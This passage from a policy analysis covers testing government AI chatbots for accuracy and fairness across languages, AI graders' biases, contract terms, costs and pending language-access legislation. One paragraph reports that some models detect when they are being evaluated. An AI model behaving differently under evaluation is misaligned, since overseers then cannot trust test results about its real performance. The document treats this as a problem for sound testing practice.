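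She doesn't need to create an account or identify herself, which may reassure immigrants who are afraid to contact the government. However, the letter probably has her name and address on it. The site also advises users to double-check important information, which would be hard for her if the official page is in English.

The chatbot's answers can change quickly. At first it contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election. By the next day it had stopped answering certain political questions, although it still contradicted him on others, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). If the site's operators can change its political answers within a day, they could presumably correct a wrong deadline in Spanish just as fast. They could also introduce an error like that by accident, and a test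 from the week before would not reveal it.

America.gov currently only provides information. It is due to start handling forms, applications and renewals in 2027, and the examples on the site include Medicare enrollment and passport applications. A misunderstanding in Spanish could then end up in the application itself, and the applicant may not be able to read what the software has entered.

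## How compliance could be tested

An agency needs countable measures of meaningful access before it can set a rule for when to fix or withdraw a chatbot. In its 2024 letter on the health rule, HHS advised organizations to evaluate their language services regularly but did not explain how. Seven measures would cover most of what the standard requires.

| Measure | What to count | Figure that can mislead |
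|---|---|---|
| Languages offered | Share of local LEP residents whose language the agency has tested | Number of languages on the menu |
| Correct answers | Share correct and complete under the agency's rules, in each language | Average over all languages |
| Serious errors | Every one, listed separately for each language | Average quality score |
| Language gap | Difference in accuracy on matched questions | Difference in user ratings |
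| Human handoff | Share of users who reached someone who spoke their language and got a correct answer | Number of transfers started |
| Waiting time | Typical and longest waits in each language, including people who gave up | Average for answered calls |
| Next step | Share of users who can explain what they have to do and by when | Readability score |

Suppose a county has 10,000 residents with limited English proficiency, of whom 6,400 speak Spanish and 1,500 speak Vietnamese. If the agency has tested its chatbot only in those two languages, the chatbot's coverage is 79 percent, even if its menu lists 70 languages.

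The U.S. Department of Justice's 2023 guide to digital portals suggested data fields that are useful for testing handoffs to staff. Staff would record whether they offered free language help, whether the person accepted, and what kind of help the person got. One option, "unable to provide service", alerts a supervisor. The guide relied partly on the executive order that Trump later revoked, but the fields would work just as well for chatbot transfers. If 100 Vietnamese speakers ask for a person, 80 reach someone, 60 reach someone they can talk to, and 45 get a correct answer, the handoff succeeds 45 percent of the time. A vendor might instead report the 80 percent who reached someone.

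To find out whether people understood the chatbot's answer, the agency has to ask them. It can give users with limited English a realistic task to do with the chatbot, then have them explain in their own words what they would do next. U.S. Digital Response's *Spanish Translation Guide for Benefits Programs* reports that New Jersey's labor department did something similar for a new unemployment claim form. The guide drew on usability tests with native Spanish speakers and on advice from the department's bilingual call-center team. The task should have several steps. A Rutgers University poster, *Health information equity across languages in LLM tasks*, argues that accuracy on single questions is a poor measure of fairness when people need several sessions to get something done.

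### Choosing the questions

The best source of test questions is the agency's chat logs, because they show what people ask. But people stop using a chatbot that handles their language badly, and a new chatbot has no logs. The agency can fill the gaps with questions from its interpreter line, its front-desk staff and community groups.

Past mistakes are another good source of test questions. Gosciak and colleagues chose the topics for their SNAP test from federal quality-control data, which record case errors such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. They used GPT-4 to draft the questions, with advice from SNAP auditors in two states, and two experts confirmed each answer. For 25 of the 770 questions, the right answer depended on the client. For example, an older client on Social Security can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, but a younger client without a disability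 can't. An agency could use questions like these to see whether its chatbot asks for a missing fact before it answers.

The choice of questions also affects the score. The caseworker chatbot in that study answered 85 percent of the full set correctly, but 76 to 82 percent on the 45-question tests that the researchers gave to caseworkers. A vendor that picks its own questions could probably raise its score by several points without improving its product.

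The agency should then test more of the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. If 5 percent of conversations are about deadlines, appeals or losing benefits, a random sample of 300 will include only about 15 of them. It would be better to make them 150 of the 300 and report their results separately. To estimate accuracy over all conversations, the agency has to weight each group by its actual share of conversations. If the chatbot gets 98 percent of routine questions and 80 percent of high-stakes ones right, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 80 = 97.1 percent, even though it got only 89 percent of the test questions right.

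### Writing and grading them

Native speakers should write the questions in each language from scratch, because translated questions tend to be tidier than what people type. For example, the agency can ask an English speaker and a Spanish speaker to imagine that their benefits end on August 31, they have received a notice, and they want to know what to do. Each writes what they would type on a phone. The two questions have the same correct answer but need not match word for word. The writers should come from the communities the office serves, since HHS considers dialect and regional expressions a key factor in accurate translation.

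The Spanish writer may, however, ask a vaguer question than the English one, which would make the language gap look larger than it is. Using many writers reduces this problem. The agency can also test a direct translation of the English question. If the chatbot answers the translation correctly but gets the Spanish writer's own question wrong, it can write Spanish well enough but has trouble with the way people ask.

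Two graders who know both the language and the program should independently compare every answer with the agency's rules in effect on the day of the test. A third person can settle disagreements. The graders need at least four grades: correct and complete, minor error, serious error, and no answer. Without a "no answer" grade, a chatbot could look accurate in Spanish by failing to answer the hard questions.

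High agreement between graders can be misleading when most answers are correct. Two graders who each marked a random 95 percent of answers correct would still agree about 90 percent of the time. The agency should look at how often graders agreed on the answers that at least one of them marked wrong.

If two graders each spent three minutes per answer, grading the answers to 300 questions in English and Spanish would take 60 hours in total, and each further language would add 30. That is modest for a state but a lot for a small town's permit office. For a language such as Hmong, finding two qualified graders may be harder than paying them.

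The agency should repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changes, which could be often, and a policy change also requires new model answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Participants described trouble keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and a lack of trusted standards for monitoring AI after launch. The paper also notes that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them. Testers should therefore use the public chat window, where their questions look like anyone else's.

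Some questions should stay the same across tests so that the agency can compare results, and the vendor should not see any of them. NIST announced a program in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside experts can contribute questions, so a group of states could perhaps submit some about benefits in several languages. But a model's score would not show how well it works in one state's chatbot, with that state's web pages and instructions.

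### A worked example

An agency asks its chatbot 300 matched questions in English and Spanish and gets these results:

| | Spanish answer right | Spanish answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **English answer right** | 237 | 36 |
| **English answer wrong** | 12 | 15 |

The chatbot is 91 percent accurate in English and 83 percent in Spanish. The 15 questions it got wrong in both languages lower both scores equally, so the language gap depends only on the 12 that were wrong only in English (*b*) and the 36 that were wrong only in Spanish (*c*). With *n* for the number of questions:

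gap = (c − b) / n = (36 − 12) / 300 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (c − b)² / n) / n = 1.96 × √(48 − 1.92) / 300 = 0.044

The 95 percent interval is therefore about 3.6 to 12.4 points, well above zero, so the agency could not plausibly blame the gap on an unlucky choice of questions.

This simple formula can give intervals that contain the true value less often than they should. *Inference for Hit Enrichment Curves, with Applications to Drug Discovery* (2019) describes an easy correction, which is to add one to both *b* and *c*, and so two to *n*. Here the correction barely changes the interval, giving 3.4 to 12.4. Matching the questions has a larger effect, since the interval would have been 2.7 to 13.3 if the agency had asked two unrelated sets of 300 questions and got the same accuracy.

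A test of 300 questions is too small to detect a slight gap. If the tool gets 6 questions wrong only in English and 12 wrong only in Spanish, the gap is 2 points and the interval runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so the agency can't tell whether there is a gap. Narrowing the margin of error to one point would take about 2,300 questions. The best commercial models lost roughly 2 to 5.5 points on medical questions in lower-resource languages, and a 300-question test could easily miss a gap at the lower end of that range.

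The interval also assumes that the 300 questions are a random sample of those that people ask. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a particular set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and an agency needs to know the latter. Asking each question several times makes the estimate more precise because the chatbot may answer differently each time, but it doesn't test any topic that the 300 questions miss.

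### What zero serious errors allows

Now suppose none of the 300 Spanish answers contained a serious error. If the true rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about one in 20. A rate much above 1 percent is therefore unlikely, but the rate could still be about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

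At 100,000 Spanish conversations a year, with one question in each, a serious error rate of 1 percent would mean that 1,000 people get an answer that could make them lose a benefit or miss a deadline. To lower the limit to 100 people, the agency would need to test 3,000 random questions and find no serious errors.

Focusing on high-stakes questions is much more efficient. If serious errors can occur only in the 5,000 conversations about deadlines, appeals and lost benefits, then 150 flawless answers on those topics put the upper limit at 2 percent of 5,000, which is also 100 people. But errors on routine questions can be serious too. A wrong office address could make someone miss a deadline if they are dropping off a form on the last day.

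### Other checks and what they miss

Pre-approved answers are the strongest control over wording, but they go out of date when the rules change. The agency would still need to run the test, because the chatbot can return the wrong answer or have none for the question.

Reviewing real conversations afterwards can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but a small sample can miss them. If 1 percent of conversations contain a serious error and staff read 200, there is a 13 percent chance that they find none. The review also comes too late for the people in those conversations, unless the agency can identify and contact them. A reviewer may also not know enough about a user's case to see that an answer was wrong.

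Automatic quality scores can be computed for every answer. But most measure only the translation, so they don't detect errors in the source text, such as a wrong deadline, and some barely work in languages such as Fongbe. They are more useful for monitoring, since a sudden drop after an update suggests that something has broken.

Outside test callers can follow the whole route from the first question to a person who speaks the user's language, as UnidosUS did in part with Florida's Medicaid line. They could also put 300 questions of their own to any public chatbot. But they can't see the logs, so they have to guess which questions are common. They also usually have to stop when the service asks for a case number, and each call takes time from staff who could be helping applicants.

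### AI graders

Grading takes so much work that agencies will be tempted to give it to another AI model. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compares three possible graders: OpenAI's GPT-6.1, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, and Jev, a cheaper model that outputs probabilities instead of text.

| Test | GPT-6.1 | Jev | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether an answer to a multiple-choice question is right, 23 languages | 96% | 90% | 83% |
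| Giving the same verdict as in English, 22 other languages | 98% | 93% | 86% |
| Checking whether source passages support a sentence, 5 languages | 74% | 69% | 74% |

*Figures from Liu and colleagues, rounded. The first and third rows average the share of good items accepted and the share of bad items rejected, so guessing would score 50 percent.*

GPT-6.1 was very good at recognizing correct answers in any language. But an agency would mostly need a grader to check a chatbot's answers against the agency's own rules, which is closer to the task in the last row. Even the best graders were wrong about a quarter of the time on that task. Liu and colleagues used GPT-6.1 at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one.

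In low-resource languages, Jev's most common new mistake was accepting wrong answers that it had rejected in English. Its verdicts in Yoruba matched its English verdicts only 77.5 percent of the time. An agency would have little reason to choose Jev for its test to save money, because even the most expensive task cost about $5 per 1,000 judgments with GPT-6.1. Grading the whole test would probably cost less than an hour of a human grader's time.

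Asking an AI grader for a score is riskier than asking for a verdict. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders the same professionally translated content in 23 languages. The graders tended to give higher scores in languages with less training text. Hindi and Hebrew scored high, while English, French and Spanish scored low, with differences of about half a point on a five-point scale. When every language had the same pass mark, pass rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. For GPT-4.1-mini, an older OpenAI model, the difference was 14 to 20 points.

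These graders could still pick the better of two answers more than 90 percent of the time in most languages, so the usual way of validating them would not have revealed the bias. In one of the tests, Vietnamese was among the three languages that GPT-4.1-mini scored most generously. An agency that relied on such scores could conclude that its Vietnamese answers were as good as its English ones when they were worse. Newer graders may be less biased, but the agency would have to test them for this bias.

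A model's ability to write a language does not predict how reliably it can grade text in that language, according to *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which covers 27 languages. In a study of Bashkir, a language of Russia, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), AI graders rated the language of the old model GPT-2 above that of a newer Russian model, but native speakers ranked them the other way round. Consistency across languages is weak evidence that the grading is accurate because, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out, a grader can be consistently wrong.

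Researchers often use AI graders without the necessary checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used AI graders in several languages or in low-resource languages. Eight included no direct check of the grader, and none covered an Indigenous language of the Americas. The review recommends comparing the grader's judgments with people's in each language, at least on a small sample.

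An agency could sensibly use an AI grader to sort the chatbot's answers and have people grade everything it rejects and a random sample of what it accepts. Without the sample, nobody would see the wrong answers that the grader accepted. The grader should be a different model from the one behind the chatbot, since models tend to overrate their own output.

### Labels for unreviewed translation

Another option is to warn users with labels. ASTM International, a standards organization, introduced two in the 2023 edition of its translation standard, F2575: "Bilingually Reviewed Translation" and "Unedited Machine Translation". ASTM's *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2024) proposed replacing them with "Professionally Verified Translation" and "Un-Verified Translation". *Labels for Translation Output* (Melby, 2024) explains that the old labels did not show whether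 the reviewer was a qualified professional. "Un-Verified" would also cover work by an unqualified human.

A label describes how someone produced a translation, not whether it is correct. A professional translation with a mistake could therefore carry a better label than a perfect machine translation, which would still count as unverified. The current edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025) sets no quality metrics and excludes interpreting.

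Labels suit chatbots poorly because every answer translated live would need the same warning, whether it was about parking or an appeal, and users would probably learn to ignore it. Melby suggests linking the label to the source text and to whoever takes responsibility for the translation. For someone who can't read the English source, the name of a responsible office would be more useful than a link to the text. Melby also acknowledges that the users of translations had "not yet been sufficiently consulted". An agency could test a label by showing it to only some users and comparing how many in each group contact the office to confirm an important answer.

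### Contract terms

An agency that licenses its chatbot can run these tests properly only if the contract allows it. The contract should give the agency:

- transcripts in the original language, with the passages the chatbot retrieved and the version of the model;
- a test copy before each update, and the old version until the new one passes;
- the right to let outside auditors run tests and publish the results;
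- a ban on using the test questions to train or adjust the chatbot.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) already requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before launch, monitor it afterwards and offer timely human review, according to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025). AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as access to government services. An agency could argue that a chatbot falls outside this definition because it only gives information, even though a parent may rely on its answer to decide when to apply.

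A second OMB memo, on buying AI, covers contracts from solicitations issued since September 30, 2025, according to the National Law Review. Under a later memo, agencies should request enough documentation to assess how a vendor manages risk, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). None of these memos binds states, but a state could copy their terms.

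Access to logs creates a privacy problem. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that an organization can't legally share without consent, and that times and details can identify a user even without a name. Immigrants who ask about benefits may have particular reason to worry. The agency can remove names and case numbers and have auditors read the logs on its own computers. It should also delete logs after a set period, but if it deletes them too soon, it can't find the people who got a wrong answer. Audit rights in a contract also achieve nothing if the agency never uses them.

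### Parity or minimum accuracy

Once it has the results, an agency needs a standard for judging them. A parity standard limits the language gap, while a minimum-accuracy standard sets a floor for every language. Here is how three invented chatbots would fare if the gap could be at most 5 points and accuracy had to be at least 90 percent:

| Chatbot | English | Spanish | Gap | Parity | Minimum accuracy |
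|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 60% | 2 points | Pass | Fail |
| B | 99% | 92% | 7 points | Fail | Pass |
| C | 96% | 94% | 2 points | Pass | Pass |

A parity standard alone would rank chatbot A above chatbot B, although B gives Spanish speakers far better answers. An agency could even meet that standard by making its English answers worse. With only a minimum standard, the agency could improve only its English answers once Spanish reached 90 percent. The chatbot in the worked example, at 91 percent in English and 83 percent in Spanish, would fail both standards.

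Existing laws contain elements of both parity and minimum standards, but none sets a numerical standard. Washington, D.C., promises people with limited English that their participation will be "equal to" that of English speakers, which is a parity standard. The health rule and the SNAP rules call for accurate help or service, which is closer to a minimum.

Whichever standard it uses, the agency should have to show that the chatbot meets it, not just that the test failed to prove otherwise. Suppose the agency asks 30 questions in each language, and the chatbot gets one wrong only in English and four wrong only in Spanish. The gap is 10 points, but the interval runs from about −4 to 24, so the agency could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference". It would be better to require the whole interval to be below the limit. Chatbot C could pass with 300 questions if it had the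 2-point gap from the earlier example, where the interval ended at 4.8. Similarly, chatbot B's 92 percent would not quite prove that it meets the 90 percent minimum, because its interval starts at about 89.

The most sensible standard would combine the two and add a much stricter limit on serious errors, since even chatbot C could be getting deadlines wrong. To choose the minimum, the agency could give the same questions to its bilingual staff and telephone interpreters. If they answer 85 percent correctly, a minimum of 95 percent could force the agency to withdraw a chatbot that is more accurate than the people who would replace it.

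## The case for and against a duty for AI tools

An agency could set its own limit on serious errors without a law requiring one. The dispute over whether the law should require a limit is partly about AI and partly about the older question of whether government owes people service in languages other than English. There are four main positions.

The Justice Department holds that agencies have no general duty to serve people in languages other than English, and need only avoid intentional discrimination and obey any specific statute that applies. In its July 2025 memo, the department recommended using AI to cut the cost of whatever translation remains. It also planned to list its own non-English services and phase out the unnecessary ones.

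Advocates such as NILC argue that existing language-access duties should apply to AI unchanged, as did about 60 members of Congress in an August 2025 letter (Office of Rep. Judy Chu, 2025). The members also asked how agencies would check the accuracy of AI translation, and what remedy a person has if a translation differs from the "authoritative" English.

The Language Access for All Act would regulate AI translation directly. All four of its House sponsors also signed the letter. They see no conflict between the two, because existing law covers recipients of federal money, while the bill covers federal agencies.

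**A duty for high-stakes uses only.** The closest model is the 2024 health rule, which requires human review only for critical or difficult text (Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations*, 2024). Sonny Hashmi, a former federal technology official, gave Nextgov/FCW a practical reason for drawing the line there: AI translation generally gets worse in legal and policy documents, where a mistake can make someone lose a benefit.

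The Justice Department accepts a small part of the high-stakes position. Its memo advises agencies to translate "mission critical" services accurately, but it doesn't advise them to have a person check the result.

The positions lead to quite different results for a state chatbot. The third row assumes that a state copied the federal bill.

| Position | Spanish answer about a renewal deadline | Spanish answer about office hours | English-only chatbot |
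|---|---|---|---|
| English first | No check required unless a specific rule demands one | No check required | Lawful unless officials meant to discriminate |
| Existing duties | Human review for Medicaid; "accurate" service for SNAP | Usually no human review | Often lawful if Spanish help is available another way |
| New AI rule | A qualified person must verify it | The same | Probably unlawful |
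| High-stakes duty | Human review, an approved reply or a handoff | No human review | Lawful unless another rule requires Spanish |

A rule that regulates only AI translation lets an agency comply by not translating anything. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to pair the rule with a duty to offer services in other languages.

### English teaching as an alternative

In making the case for English, the Attorney General cited cost, but she also argued that a shared language helps people find work and take part in civic life, and that extensive translation could slow assimilation. Speaking English does bring large advantages, and few supporters of language access would deny it.

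Translation doesn't necessarily keep people from learning English. Marina Lipkovskaya, who runs an organization for Eastern European immigrants, told the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights that all of her clients with limited English were looking for classes. Others said that their clients couldn't afford classes or had no way to get to them. These answers are more telling because the Commission hadn't asked about English classes, though only 20 organizations replied to its survey. If cost and transport are the obstacles, withdrawing the Spanish chatbot wouldn't remove them, but paying for classes would help.

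Classes also take too long to solve the immediate problem. A parent who gets a renewal notice in July cannot learn enough English by mid-August to understand it. The number of people with limited English proficiency rose from 27.6 million in 2023 to about 28.5 million in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

The memo's praise for AI also weakens its argument that dropping Spanish would save money. If AI can produce the Spanish text for almost nothing, dropping it saves little more than the cost of checking it.

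### Could strict review leave people with English only?

Opponents of a strict duty reasonably worry that agencies will respond by offering fewer languages. Maryland left an AI assistant out of its benefits portal because officials weren't comfortable with one, and Washington's licensing agency removed its foreign-language phone options after an embarrassing fault. Neither decision was a response to a review requirement, but both suggest that cautious agencies will avoid or remove tools they see as a liability.

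Michael Boyce, who led work on generative AI at U.S. Digital Response, told Nextgov/FCW that agencies shouldn't simply turn on a translation tool and assume it works. But he said they also create risks when they decline to use a tool that could speed up translation and improve access.

The reply is that a wrong answer can be worse than no answer. The parent knows she has to find help elsewhere if a chatbot offers only English, but she may stop looking if it gives her the wrong date in fluent Spanish.

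A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. Suppose 1,000 Spanish-speaking parents need to renew, and 700 of them would do so on time without a Spanish chatbot, through relatives, community groups or luck. The state then introduces one that gives the right deadline 92 percent of the time, and every parent follows its answer. Now 920 renew on time, 220 more than before, but if the errors fall at random, 56 of the 80 who miss the deadline would have met it without the chatbot.

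Whether to accept that trade is a moral question as well as a statistical one. The 56 families have a grievance against the state that the 300 who would have missed the deadline anyway do not. Still, keeping the chatbot offline would leave 220 more families without benefits, and it is hard to see why those losses should count for so little. The better response is to use the chatbot and reduce the 80, for instance by having a translator approve its replies about deadlines.

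### Replacing interpreters or filling a gap

The result changes if the parents already had good help. Suppose 950 of them would have renewed on time with a telephone interpreter service, but the state closes it to pay for the chatbot. The switch then causes a net loss of 30 renewals, even though the chatbot is as accurate as before.

An agency therefore can't justify a chatbot by saying that imperfect help is better than none unless people would otherwise get no help. Its critics also can't assume that people would otherwise reach a good interpreter. When UnidosUS last tested Florida's Medicaid line, the line cut off 45 percent of Spanish calls. If interpreters on such a line gave the right answer 95 percent of the time, only about 52 percent of first calls would produce a right answer.

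The Justice Department's memo suggests that federal agencies may use AI as a replacement. According to Nextgov/FCW, the administration's Department of Government Efficiency had reportedly canceled at least ten translation or language-service contracts. New Jersey instead gave AI to the staff of its unemployment system and kept people in the process.

Some people, such as speakers of mainly oral languages, will need a human however accurate text chatbots become. A sensible condition would be that an agency may not cut its interpreter service for a language until tests show that speakers of that language do at least as well without it. An agency might meet that condition fairly soon for routine questions in Spanish, but it might not in Somali, judging by the evidence from Seattle's children's hospital.

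### What language help costs

The Office of Management and Budget's *Assessment of the Total Benefits and Costs of Implementing Executive Order* (2002), prepared at Congress's request, estimated the cost of language help at $25.2 million a year for food stamps, now called SNAP, and about $8.5 million for motor vehicle offices. Both figures relied heavily on spending in California and assumed that agencies were starting from nothing, though many already offered some language help. Government Executive's *Improving access for non-English speakers is costly, report says* (2002) reported an estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for improving language help across all levels of government.

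The food stamp estimate appears to contain a mistake. A footnote puts extra pay for bilingual staff at $28.4 million nationwide, but the total includes only $21 million. The difference is exactly California's share, so the office seems to have left that state out. The same thing happened with telephone interpreters. With both corrected, the estimate looks like this:

| Food stamp language help, 2002 | Cost per year |
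|---|---|
| Extra pay for bilingual staff | $28.4 million |
| Telephone interpreters | $3.2 million |
| Written translation | $1.9 million |
| Total | about $33 million |

*Calculated from the Office of Management and Budget's figures. The total leaves out $2.6 million of extra staff time, as the original did.*

That comes to about $109 a year for each of the 307,500 households that the office expected to need help, less than the $158 in food stamps that the average household received each month. In total, language help cost about a quarter of 1 percent of what the program paid out.

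About 85 percent of the money went to bilingual staff, most of whom would still be needed today. A chatbot can answer questions, but state employees have to conduct SNAP interviews. AI could replace much of the written translation, which was the smallest item. A chatbot therefore probably won't eliminate most of a state's language costs.

The Office of Management and Budget did not put a dollar value on the benefits, though it expected some savings. Bilingual staff could spare people repeat visits, for example, while an interpreter might double the length of an interview. In the letter published by Rep. Judy Chu's office, members of Congress similarly argued that people who can't understand tax forms make mistakes or don't file, and that the government loses revenue as a result.

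The immigration service paid $1.79 a minute for telephone interpreters in 2002, or about $107 for an hour-long interview. That is a poor guide to current prices, so an agency should use the rate in its own contract. AI is far cheaper. Grading each chatbot answer with GPT-6.1 cost about half a cent in the most expensive task that Liu and colleagues tested, and producing an answer probably costs no more than a few cents.

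Human review is now the main cost of a strict duty. If a qualified reviewer costs $40 an hour, including benefits and overhead, and takes three minutes per answer, each review costs $2. For a chatbot that has 100,000 Spanish conversations a year and gives one answer in each, reviewing every answer would cost $200,000 a year. If 5,000 of those answers were about deadlines, appeals or lost benefits, reviewing only those would cost $10,000.

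The second figure is too optimistic, because someone has to be available when the question arrives. Spreading 5,000 questions over 2,000 office hours a year gives two or three an hour, or less than eight minutes of work per hour. Paying a person to do nothing else would cost $80,000. An agency could keep the cost close to $10,000 only if the reviewer had other work to do between questions.

Dedicated reviewers are harder to justify for smaller languages. If Hmong speakers ask 50 high-stakes questions a year, no single agency will keep a Hmong reviewer on standby. An agency could share reviewers with other states or connect those users directly to an interpreter.

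### Where to draw the high-stakes line

Limiting review to high-stakes answers makes a duty much more affordable, but the chatbot has to identify them. If it flags 90 percent of the 5,000 high-stakes questions each year, 500 answers still go out without review. At a serious error rate of 5 percent, 25 people get a harmful answer that the rule should have stopped. An agency would have to test for missed questions in each language.

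Some extra caution costs little, but the expense and delays grow as the chatbot flags more questions. If the agency set it to flag twice as many, review would take another 250 hours a year, or $10,000 at the same assumed rate. Some people asking about parking would also have to wait several minutes for an answer.

Emergencies make the line even harder to draw, because the most important messages may also be the most urgent. The congressional letter describes a Spanish-speaking family in Mayfield, Kentucky, who survived a 2021 tornado because they received an alert in Spanish moments before the tornado destroyed their home. A translation held back for careful review would have reached them too late. The health rule allows later review in urgent situations, and agencies can also have standard warnings translated in advance.

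### The Language Access for All Act

Representative Grace Meng introduced the *Language Access for All Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on January 22, and the House referred it to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In July, Senators Andy Kim, Mazie Hirono and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a companion bill, according to Maui Now's *Hirono co-sponsors bill to protect federal language access services* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

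The Act would reach a federal chatbot such as America.gov, but not a state's SNAP chatbot. Its main provisions on AI are strict:

- An agency may not "fully replace" qualified language services with AI or machine translation.
- A qualified human translator or interpreter must "verify any use" of either one.
- The agency must publish the tool's error rates, limitations and data sources every year, and correct inaccuracies that users report.
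- The agency's inspector general must audit its AI language tools at least every two years, and the Attorney General must publish a summary.

The verification clause could mean that a person must check every answer, or that a qualified person must approve the tool for a particular use. Under the first reading, an agency could not run a live multilingual chatbot at all, even for office hours. The bill would then be stricter than the health rule, with no exception for minor questions or emergencies. Under the second, testing before launch might be enough. The requirement to publish error rates fits the second reading better, since an agency that checked every answer would have few errors left to report. But another clause requires qualified translators and interpreters to review and validate the AI services, and a court could cite it for either reading. Congress should clarify which reading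 it intends before passing the bill.

The ban on replacement is also unclear. One clause bars an agency from "fully" replacing its human services, while another bars AI services from replacing "any qualified translators and interpreters". An agency that used AI to cut its interpreters from ten to nine would comply with the first clause but probably break the second. Both clauses apply regardless of quality, so if AI became reliably better than the interpreters in some language, the ban would protect their jobs at the expense of the people they serve. That seems a remote possibility for Somali but less so for Spanish.

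Publishing error rates is the bill's best idea because it would let outsiders compare tools, but the comparisons would work only if agencies used similar tests. The bill directs NIST to provide validation protocols, which could supply a common method, and the inspectors general could catch agencies that ignored it.

Anyone who faced a language barrier could complain through a public system run by the Attorney General. The agency would have 60 days to respond, and the Attorney General would report each year on complaints by agency, language and program. Sixty days is much shorter than the waits people have had, but a parent who had lost her food assistance could still wait two months for an answer.

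Enforcement would depend mostly on the Justice Department, which is currently trying to reduce multilingual services. The Attorney General could also waive a technical standard for two years if an agency called it an undue burden. The U.S. Senate's *Language Access for All Act of 2026* (2026) handles this problem better than the House version because it expressly allows an aggrieved person to sue. The House bill says only that a violation "may trigger" remedies by aggrieved parties or the Attorney General. That difference could decide whether the law has any effect under an administration that dislikes it.

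### The Commission's recommendations

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights took a more moderate view, advising agencies that they can use machine translation and AI to save money if they have a system, such as human review, to ensure accuracy. For written translations, it recommended a second translator and a check by members of the intended audience. It did not propose a ban on replacing interpreters with AI.

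The Commission urged Congress to consider making Clinton's revoked order a statute that covers both federal agencies and recipients of federal funding. Congress could use the four factors from the old guidance or follow the formula in Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act. With a formula, a chatbot vendor would know exactly which languages to support. The four factors could protect a small group with an urgent need, but an agency couldn't be sure it had done enough. The Commission also advised agencies to concentrate translation where many people need it and use pay-as-you-go telephone interpreters elsewhere, which is a sensible way to serve languages that a chatbot handles badly.

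The Commission's chair, Rochelle Garza, wrote that a majority had adopted the recommendations. Commissioner Glenn Magpantay, who led the investigation, described the vote on a federal statute as unanimous and bipartisan. Three commissioners added their own statements.

Garza argued that Trump's order undermines language access by leaving decisions to individual agencies. She pointed out that fluent English speakers also struggle with leases, consent forms and government services, and that a language barrier makes serious misunderstandings more likely.

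Stephen Gilchrist defended the order. He thought it made sense to let agencies decide how to serve people, and he did not expect government to accommodate the least common of more than 350 languages. But he wrote that agencies should make an effort where many people have limited English, particularly on public health and economic opportunity. He saw considerable promise in AI but warned that it struggles with dialects and slang. He also warned that some people lack the money, skills or internet access to use it.

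Magpantay called the order "mostly symbolic". He was more concerned about the loss of Clinton's order, and he urged Congress to pass the Language Access for All Act and give individuals a right to sue.

Gilchrist and his colleagues disagree less than their views of the order suggest. He accepts that numbers and importance, two of the four factors, should guide language help, and none of the three would rely on AI alone. They differ mainly over whether an agency that disagrees should be free to do less.

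### Equal quality in Canada

Canada's Official Languages Act goes further than most American law by giving people a right to federal services in English or French, at least where there is significant demand. In *DesRochers v. Canada* (2009), French speakers in Ontario complained about a federally supported economic development service. The Supreme Court of Canada held that services in the two languages must be of equal quality, and that identical services may not meet this standard if the two communities have different needs. For example, a chatbot that gives everyone the same links to English pages would serve French speakers less well.

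But the Court also said that equality does not guarantee any minimum quality. An American duty modeled on Canada's, like any parity standard, would therefore also need to set a minimum.

It would also have to cover far more languages. Canada can pay for equal quality because it promises it in only two languages. A state that promised equal quality in 70 would either break the promise or stop offering most of those languages. It could more realistically promise equal quality in the few languages that large numbers of its residents speak, and a quick transfer to a qualified interpreter in the rest.
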